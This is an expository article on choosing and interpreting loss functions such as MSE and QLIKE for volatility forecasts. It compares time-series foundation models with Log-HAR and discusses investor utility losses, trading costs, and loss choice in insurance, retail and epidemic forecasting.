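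Squaring even a correct forecast of mean volatility gives a variance forecast that is too low by the variance of volatility. Suppose volatility will be 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its mean is 2, which squares to 4, but the variance will be 1 or 9, with a mean of 5. A volatility forecast of 2 has an expected squared error of 1.00, better than the 1.06 for a forecast of √5. QLIKE reverses this ranking, with an expected loss of 0.538 for a variance forecast of 4 and 0.511 for a forecast of 5.

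The shortfall grows with the horizon, because volatility a month ahead is harder to predict than volatility tomorrow. On average, realised variance exceeded the squared forecasts by 3–72%, depending on the model and horizon. The excess rose from 15% at one day to 56% at 22 days for TimesFM, and from 13% to 31% for Log-HAR.

Log-HAR's smaller shortfall at 22 days may be partly due to how the study runs the model. Log-HAR forecasts one day at a time and uses each forecast as an input for the next. Each step includes a correction for converting logarithms back to volatility, so the corrections build up over the 22 steps. The study applies the correction only once to ARMA and ARFIMA, two other models of log volatility, and realised variance exceeded their 22-day forecasts by about 50%.

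### How much QLIKE the level accounts for

The cost of a wrong level is easy to calculate. Let L be the average of x/h, the ratio of realised to forecast variance. If an analyst multiplies every forecast by a constant c, average QLIKE becomes

L/c + log c + terms that don't depend on c

This is lowest at c = L, so the best multiplier is the average ratio itself. Using it reduces average QLIKE by

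L − 1 − log L

For TimesFM at 22 days, L is 1.558 and the reduction is 0.115. For Log-HAR, L is 1.307 and the reduction is 0.039. The difference, 0.075, is nearly all of the 0.080 gap between their QLIKE averages. At five days, the same calculation gives 0.018, which matches the whole gap. (These figures are approximate because they use the average L across assets.)

This calculation uses hindsight, because L is known only after the evaluation ends. The study therefore also makes a real-time adjustment, multiplying each variance forecast by the model's average ratio of realised to forecast variance over its last 250 forecasts with known outcomes. The next table shows each model's QLIKE relative to Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets, before and after adjusting every model, including Log-HAR, in this way.

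| Model | 1 day, before | 1 day, after | 5 days, before | 5 days, after | 22 days, before | 22 days, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 1.016 | 0.989 | 1.016 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 1.060 | 1.001 | 1.149 | 1.037 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 1.065 | 0.991 | 1.088 | 0.985 | 1.180 | 1.031 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 0.983 | 1.113 | 0.996 | 1.260 | 1.034 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.582 | 1.588 | 1.626 | 1.024 | 1.096 |

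Before the adjustment, TTM is the only network that beats Log-HAR at all three horizons. Afterwards it falls behind at one and five days, so its lead there came from forecasts closer to the right level. TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai gain on Log-HAR and match or beat it at both horizons. Lag-Llama remains far behind, so its problem at these horizons is that it tracks changes in volatility poorly.

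A second adjustment leads to the same conclusion about TTM. The study calculates Log-HAR's expected variance directly, assuming that log volatility is normally distributed, instead of squaring the model's volatility forecast. This change alone puts Log-HAR ahead of TTM by 1.4% at one day and 1.0% at five days.

TTM's forecasts still contain information that Log-HAR's lack. Averaging the two volatility forecasts gives QLIKE ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982 at the three horizons, slightly better than either model alone. About 90% of the combination's gain over the average loss of its two members comes from differences between their forecasts, and the rest comes from the level. For most assets, though, the model confidence set contains both models.

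### The limits of adjusting in real time

At 22 days, TimesFM's ratio falls from 1.149 to 1.037, but mostly because the adjustment makes Log-HAR worse. Log-HAR's QLIKE falls by 2.4% at one day and 1.2% at five days, but rises by 12.5% at 22 days. TimesFM's adjusted loss is therefore about 1.17 times Log-HAR's original loss (1.037 × 1.125), no better than the 1.149 before the adjustment.

A multiplier estimated from past forecasts is unreliable at long horizons. If volatility jumps without warning, realised variance might be 50 times a forecast made a month earlier. That one ratio raises a 250-day average by about 0.2, so it inflates every forecast for the next year. The hindsight calculation is better evidence that the level explains the 22-day gap, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have closed it at the time.

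The study's more flexible correction does even worse. It regresses past volatility on past forecasts and adjusts the next forecast using the estimated intercept and slope. At one day, this brings TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai to about the accuracy of the unadjusted TTM. At 22 days, it raises every model's QLIKE, including Log-HAR's from 0.545 to 0.798.

Further training also mainly changed the level of the forecasts. The study trained all of TTM's parameters on more than 2,000 US stocks by minimising squared error. This made QLIKE worse at one and five days but better at 22 days, where training had raised the forecasts. For Sundial, another network, the effect depended on the training method. One method lowered the five-day forecasts and worsened their QLIKE. Another raised the forecasts at every horizon, which worsened QLIKE at one day and improved it at 22. The spread of errors in log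 volatility changed by at most 2.5%.

### The right target with the wrong weights

Fitting a model directly on variance avoids the squaring problem but can give a worse QLIKE. In the main comparison, the study fits HAR on volatility, and its one-day QLIKE is 0.999 times Log-HAR's. When HAR is fitted on variance by least squares, the ratio is 1.187.

| HAR fitted on | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
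| Volatility | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Variance | 1.187 | 1.137 | 1.049 |

The variance regression estimates mean variance, the forecast that minimizes expected QLIKE, but it gives turbulent days far more influence over the coefficients. At the one-day horizon, that influence raises the loss much more than the shortfall from squaring volatility forecasts does. By 22 days the shortfall is larger, and the variance regression scores slightly better than the squared volatility forecasts. The longer-horizon comparison also reflects a difference in method, because the study forecasts volatility step by step but variance in a single step.

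This also changes how to read the results for HAR's extensions. HAR-J, which adds a measure of price jumps, has a one-day ratio of 1.181, compared with 0.999 for plain HAR. The jump measure explains little of that gap, because the study fits HAR-J on variance, and plain HAR fitted the same way has almost the same ratio as HAR-J. Correcting the level in real time doesn't help HAR-J, whose ratio rises to 1.200.

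HAR-J was slightly better than plain HAR before March 2020 and much worse afterwards. The study attributes the change to measurement noise in the extra predictors, which grows with volatility. Plain HAR fitted on variance does just as badly over the whole period, so the extreme days of March 2020 probably also distorted the least-squares coefficients while those days were in the estimation window.

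### Checking whether the level causes a disagreement

An analyst who finds that MSE and QLIKE disagree can check for a level problem without refitting any model:

1. Convert all forecasts to variances and compute both losses on that scale. If the disagreement disappears, it came from comparing volatilities with variances.
2. Compute L for each model, and from it L − 1 − log L, the part of its average QLIKE that a constant multiplier would remove.
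3. Adjust every model's forecasts in real time with the same rule, using only outcomes known when each forecast was made.
4. Recompute the losses and compare each model with its own earlier score as well as with its rivals.

The comparison with its own earlier score would have caught the problem at 22 days, where TimesFM gained on Log-HAR without becoming more accurate.

The best multiplier under MSE is the sum of xh divided by the sum of h², whereas under QLIKE it is the average of x/h. In the example with nine calm days and one turbulent day, using today's variance as the forecast gives a best multiplier of 0.86 under MSE and 1.43 under QLIKE. No single rescaling would suit both losses, so the disagreement comes from the model's shape as well as its level.

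Both sets of scores are worth reporting. The original scores are relevant to someone who will use the forecasts as issued, while the adjusted scores matter more to someone who has a record of past forecasts and can correct their level. For the User who can make that correction, TimesFM was a better choice than TTM for one-day-ahead forecasts.

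## Choosing the loss by what the forecast is for

Patton's theorem excludes absolute error, squared log error and many other losses only when the goal is to forecast the variance. Patton adds that these losses are not invalid in themselves. A forecast user should choose one of them if it describes what they care about, but the quantity to forecast is then something other than the variance.

Squared error on standard deviations, (|r| − √h)², gives better scores to forecasts that are too low for an analyst who wants the variance. Those forecasts are correct for someone whose costs are proportional to this loss.

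### From a decision to a loss

To build a loss function from a forecast's use, an analyst needs to know what action the user takes for each forecast and the payoff from that action under each outcome. The loss is the payoff from acting on a perfect forecast minus the payoff from acting on the forecast that was made.

Take an investor who divides wealth between a risk-free account and one asset, whose expected return exceeds the risk-free rate by a known amount m. If the investor puts a fraction a of wealth in the asset and the variance turns out to be x, the investor's utility is

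am − ½γa²x

where γ measures risk aversion. Given a forecast h, the best choice is a = m/(γh), so a higher forecast means a smaller holding. Subtracting the resulting utility from the utility with a perfect forecast gives the loss

(m²/2γ) × (x − h)²/(xh²)

The slope of this loss with respect to h is proportional to (h − x)/h³, so it belongs to Patton's family with b = −3. It is therefore robust, and the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the variance. But it gives calm periods even more weight than QLIKE does, because the investor holds the most when the forecast is low.

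The investor's loss is also asymmetric. If the forecast is half the true variance, the investor holds twice the right amount, and the extra risk cancels the whole benefit of investing. If the forecast is double the true variance, the investor holds half the right amount and still keeps three quarters of the benefit.

West, Edison and Cho made an early comparison of this kind in 1993, ranking models of exchange-rate variance by an investor's utility. They pointed out the same asymmetry, which MSE lacks. Patton cites their utility-based loss as economically meaningful but notes that the best forecast under such losses is not generally the variance. The investor above is an exception because, for any given holding, utility is linear in x. Noise in an unbiased proxy therefore averages out, as it does under MSE and QLIKE.

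### An investor who holds volatility constant

Many investors instead aim for constant volatility, and a small change in the assumptions then produces a loss that isn't robust. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* studies an investor who assumes a constant Sharpe ratio, S, which is the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. The share of wealth the investor puts in the asset is S/γ divided by the forecast volatility, where γ is risk aversion. The study sets S = 0.4 and γ = 2, which gives a target volatility of 20% a year, so the investor puts all wealth in the asset when the forecast is 20% and half when it is 40%.

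The study's formula for yearly utility, as a fraction of wealth, is

(S²/γ) × [√(x/h) − ½x/h]

A perfect forecast earns S²/2γ, or 4% of wealth a year. Subtracting the formula from this gives the loss

4% × (1 − √(x/h))²

A forecast of half the true variance costs 0.69% of wealth a year, and one of double the true variance costs 0.34%. Like QLIKE, this loss depends only on the ratio x/h and is larger when the forecast is too low.

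Unlike QLIKE, it contains the square root of x, so its best forecast is above the expected variance, by 9% if log variance is normal with a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier examples. This is because the formula includes a higher expected return on days when volatility turns out to be high. If expected returns depended only on the volatility people could foresee the evening before, the best forecast would be the expected variance.

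For small errors, the investor's annual loss is about 2% of QLIKE. Log-HAR's one-day QLIKE of 0.194 would therefore cost the investor about 39 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), compared with 46 in the study. By the same approximation, switching from Log-HAR to TTM, the small pre-trained network, is worth roughly 1 basis point, compared with 2 in the study. The gain is statistically significant for one-day and five-day forecasts but not for 22-day forecasts.

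Trading costs change the ranking. The table shows the difference from Log-HAR in basis points a year, averaged over 50 assets, for one-day forecasts. Under full costs, the investor pays the bid–ask spread on every daily adjustment. Under gradual trading, the investor moves 15% of the way to the new target each day and pays the same spread.

| Forecast | No costs | Full costs | Gradual trading |
|---|---|---|---|
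| TTM | 2.1 | 20.7 | 6.8 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | −4.0 | 22.5 | −2.4 |
| HAR-J | −6.1 | −2.2 | 6.1 |
| Moirai-MoE | 0.6 | −9.5 | 5.3 |
| Perfect forecast | 45.5 | −95.4 | 0.3 |

With full costs, the perfect forecast earns less than any of the 17 models. It follows every movement in realised variance, so the investor trades 73 times total wealth in a year, compared with 29 times for Log-HAR and 24 for TTM. The small version of Chronos-Bolt earns the most because its forecasts change little from day to day, although it is less accurate than Log-HAR under QLIKE.

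No loss in Patton's family can represent these costs, because they depend on yesterday's forecast as well as today's. An investor who pays them wants forecasts that change less from day to day than the best variance forecasts do.

Without costs, QLIKE was a better guide than MSE to what this investor would earn. TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 and both versions of Chronos-Bolt had a lower one-day MSE than Log-HAR, but the investor would earn 0.3 to 4.6 basis points less using their forecasts.

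### The assumptions behind an economic ranking

Patton and Sheppard warn that the result of an economic comparison usually depends on the investor's assumed utility, the assumed distribution of returns or the option pricing model, as well as on the variance forecast. They argue that using such comparisons requires a convincing economic argument specific to the application.

For example, a bank might compute Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days, by multiplying the forecast standard deviation by 2.33, the correct multiplier for normal returns. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the correct multiplier is 2.57. With 2.33, the true variance produces too many breaches, while a variance forecast 22% too high produces the correct number of breaches. A test based on breaches would therefore reject the better variance forecast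 because of an error in the multiplier.

The same problem arises in option pricing, where the variance forecast that gives the smallest pricing errors may not be the true variance if the pricing model is wrong. Patton and Sheppard note that this doesn't matter to a trader who will use that pricing model anyway. It does matter to a researcher who wants to know which variance forecast is best.

They single out mean-variance portfolio choice and hedging as applications where the correct covariance matrix improves performance without strong extra assumptions. The simplest case is choosing the portfolio with the lowest variance. Suppose two uncorrelated assets have variances of 1 and 4. Weights of 80% and 20% minimize the portfolio variance, at 0.8. An investor who believes the variances are equal holds half of each and gets a variance of 1.25. No other covariance forecast can lead to a lower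 variance than the true one, whatever the distribution of returns.

But this comparison can't distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same portfolio. Forecasts of 2 and 8 give the same 80–20 split as the correct 1 and 4, even though they are twice as high. Patton and Sheppard suggest testing many portfolios made from subsets of the assets. With a single asset, the investor has nothing to divide, so the method can't be used to evaluate the forecast.

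### The least accurate forecasts earned the most

Pollok found a conflict between forecast accuracy and trading profit. Pollok forecast the next day's realised variance for all 1,078 companies in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019, then traded options based on the forecasts.

The benchmarks are HAR and a rolling average of squared returns. The LASSO, a regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero, uses the past variances and returns of all the companies at once. PCA-HAR adds to HAR three factors that summarise common movements in variance. The last forecast is a simple average of the models' forecasts.

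The trading strategy compares each volatility forecast with the option market's implied volatility. Every day it ranks the companies by the ratio of the two, buys straddles on the top fifth and sells straddles on the bottom fifth. A straddle combines a call and a put option, and gains value when the share price moves far in either direction.

| Forecast | RMSE, average company (thousandths) | RMSE, pooled (thousandths) | QLIKE, pooled | Average daily return | Daily Sharpe ratio |
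|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.52 | 1.59 | 0.26 | 1.39% | 0.63 |
| LASSO | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.34 | 1.18% | 0.57 |
| Rolling average | 0.63 | 1.34 | 0.64 | 1.43% | 0.58 |
| Average of models | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 1.95% | 0.79 |
| PCA-HAR | 1.70 | 2.56 | 3.18 | 2.06% | 0.80 |

(RMSE is the square root of MSE. Pollok prints the log h + x/h formula for QLIKE, but with variances this small it would give values of around −7, so the reported figures must be in the normalised form.)

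HAR has the lowest absolute error and QLIKE however Pollok averages the losses. It also has the lowest RMSE for the average company and the average day, but the rolling average has the lowest RMSE when Pollok pools all the forecasts. PCA-HAR is worst under all three losses, however Pollok averages them, yet its Sharpe ratio is 27% higher than HAR's.

The strategy uses only the ranking of the companies. If a model doubles every forecast, the ranking and the trades stay the same, but MSE and QLIKE both get worse. PCA-HAR's forecasts are too high on average, at about 0.0015 compared with an average realised variance of about 0.0006. But overestimating by that factor every time would add only about 0.3 to QLIKE. The rest of PCA-HAR's QLIKE of 3.18 probably comes from forecasts that are far too low on particular days. These errors also matter less to a strategy that sorts companies into fifths.

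R² measures how well forecasts explain realised variance after the best rescaling, and it supports this reading. The two forecasts that earned the most also had the highest R² in the pooled data, at 0.24 for the average of models and 0.23 for PCA-HAR, compared with only 0.12 for HAR.

The profits deserve scepticism. A daily Sharpe ratio of 0.80 is almost 13 a year, which is not believable for a real fund. Pollok values the options at the midpoint between bid and ask and leaves out trading costs and margin requirements, even though the strategy re-forms its portfolios daily in a market with wide spreads. Pollok acknowledges that a trader could not have earned these returns.

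Pollok asks whether researchers should train volatility models on standard measures of forecast error at all. For a strategy that depends on how companies rank by volatility, a loss based on that ranking would be more suitable. But a forecast that only ranks companies correctly is no use to someone who needs the variance of one company's shares.

### Insurance, spare parts and epidemics

Actuaries face the same choice of weights when they forecast insurance claims. They commonly use squared error, Poisson deviance and gamma deviance, which correspond to b = 0, −1 and −2 in Patton's family. The two deviances are twice the losses in the family, which doesn't affect rankings. The mean is the best forecast under all three, and an insurer needs to forecast the mean if premiums are to cover total claims.

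Suppose two equally large groups of policies have expected claims of 100 and 10,000 per policy. Model A forecasts 120 for the first group and 10,000 for the second. Model B forecasts 100 and 10,200. The table shows each model's loss on the group it gets wrong, measured against expected claims.

| Loss | A, 20% too high on small policies | B, 2% too high on large policies |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 400 | 40,000 |
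| Poisson (b = −1) | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| Gamma (b = −2) | 0.0157 | 0.0002 |

B's loss is 100 times A's under squared error, A's is about 80 times B's under gamma deviance, and the two are close under Poisson deviance. An insurer worried about the total bill would care more about B's error of 200 per policy, while one worried about losing overcharged customers to competitors would care more about A's 20% error.

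The data also restrict the choice of loss. Most insurance policies have no claims in a given year, and the gamma deviance is infinite when the outcome is zero. Actuaries therefore tend to use Poisson deviance for the number of claims and gamma deviance for the size of those that occur. In a 2022 guide for actuaries and data scientists, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer advise first choosing the target, such as the mean or a quantile, and then a loss that matches it.

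Zeros cause a different problem for shops and spare-parts warehouses. Suppose a product sells nothing on seven days out of ten and five units on each of the other three. Mean demand is 1.5 units a day, but the median is zero. A forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 1.5, compared with 2.1 for a forecast of 1.5, so a shop that chose its forecasts by absolute error would never restock the product. Kolassa, who writes on retail forecasting, has warned about this problem.

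The mean may not be what the shop needs either. If each lost sale costs four times as much as each unsold unit, the average daily cost is 6 if the shop stocks nothing, 5.25 if it stocks the mean of 1.5 units, and 3.5 if it stocks five. The right target is the lowest level that demand stays within on at least 80% of days, which here is five. A suitable loss penalises a shortfall four times as heavily as an excess of the same size, which neither MSE nor QLIKE does.

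In epidemic forecasting, the main issue is again how much weight the loss gives each error. Bosse and colleagues (2023) rescored forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths in Europe on a log scale, and the models' rankings changed. Missing the start of an upswing counted for more on that scale, and missing the downturn after a peak counted less. Forecasting 200 cases when 100 occur is the same absolute error as forecasting 10,100 when 10,000 occur, but it is about 70 times as large on the log scale.

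Bosse and colleagues scored whole probability distributions with a generalisation of absolute error. A correct distribution remains the best forecast after taking logs, so the transformation did not create the bias that it creates for variances. The choice between raw and log counts therefore depends only on which errors matter more to the user. A hospital that must find beds may prefer raw patient counts, while an epidemiologist who wants to know how fast infections are growing has good reason to take logs.

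### Which loss to lead with

The case for QLIKE is strongest when a study covers both calm and turbulent periods, as Brownlees, Engle and Kelly argued in 2011. Lundquist and Eck (2024) rely on this argument in *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information*, where they evaluate forecasts made just after major news, such as the 2016 US presidential election. They write that losses like MSE "unfairly penalize forecasts made under market turbulence", whereas QLIKE allows comparisons across very different series.

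With normal returns and the squared return as the proxy, tripling volatility raises the expected MSE of a perfect forecast 81-fold but leaves its expected QLIKE unchanged. An analyst checking whether a model got worse in a crisis can therefore learn something by comparing its average QLIKE before and during the crisis, but very little by comparing its average MSE.

This argument is weaker when comparing two models over the same days. Both models then face the same turbulence, and the extra weight MSE puts on it is unfair only if percentage errors are all that matter. QLIKE's advantages for that comparison are that it usually has more statistical power and better reflects the needs of investors who hold less when volatility is high.

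MSE suits users whose costs depend on the forecast error in units of variance. For example, a dealer who trades the same number of variance swaps in all conditions loses a hundred times as much from mispricing a swap by 20% when the variance is 100 as when it is 1. MSE is also much less sensitive than QLIKE to forecasts close to zero, but a few turbulent days may determine the result.

Often nobody knows who will use the forecasts. Patton observes that this is common in academic research, where researchers choose forecasts by their average distance from the true variance. Such a study should report both MSE and QLIKE, and a Murphy diagram lets readers apply their own weights. The investor with a fixed expected return, for instance, would multiply each curve by 1/θ³, a weighting that neither loss provides.

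Authors who report several losses can emphasise whichever one favours their model, so they should name the main loss before they see the results. For stock volatility forecasts with no particular user in mind, QLIKE seems the better default, provided that no forecast is close to zero.

### Averaging across series

A study of many assets must also combine their losses, and the choice of method alone can change which model ranks first. In Pollok's study, HAR has a lower RMSE than the rolling average when RMSE is calculated for each company and then averaged, but a higher one when the data are pooled. Pooling averages all the squared errors before taking the root, which gives much more weight to the largest errors.

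The reversal can occur with only two companies. Suppose model A has an RMSE of 1 on one company and 5 on the other, and model B has 3.5 on both. A has the lower average RMSE, 3.0 against 3.5, but B has the lower pooled RMSE, 3.5 against 3.6. HAR's QLIKE is 0.26 whether it is pooled or averaged across companies, but its pooled RMSE is three times its average RMSE, which suggests that it made a few enormous errors.

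The most volatile assets dominate pooled MSE. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, five futures contracts account for 21% of Log-HAR's total one-day MSE, and five currency pairs account for less than 1%. Under QLIKE, the two groups contribute about 10% and 9%. The futures alone make the ARMA model look very poor. Its pooled MSE is 50% higher than Log-HAR's, but its MSE on the 40 stocks is 3% higher.

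Dividing each asset's loss by a benchmark's loss gives the assets similar weight, but the arithmetic mean of these ratios is biased against the model being compared with the benchmark. Suppose a model's QLIKE is half the benchmark's on one asset and double on another. The mean ratio is 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse. If the model is used as the benchmark instead, the mean is still 1.25, and the original benchmark looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. When the study's results were checked using the geometric mean, TTM was still the only model to beat Log-HAR at every horizon.

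### What to report

Readers can interpret a ranking only if they know the choices behind it. A study should therefore state:

- the target and the forecast horizon, including whether a stock's target covers the night
- the proxy, and any days the authors dropped or filled in
- the scale on which they compute each loss
- the main loss and, for QLIKE, its form
- the rule for extreme forecasts, and how many of each model's forecasts it changed
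- the method of averaging across series

A study that ranks forecasts by profit or utility should also report the rule that turns a forecast into a trade, the assumed risk aversion and the trading costs. Without knowing the costs, a reader of the volatility-targeting exercise could not tell why the small version of Chronos-Bolt ranks below Log-HAR in one column and above it in the next.
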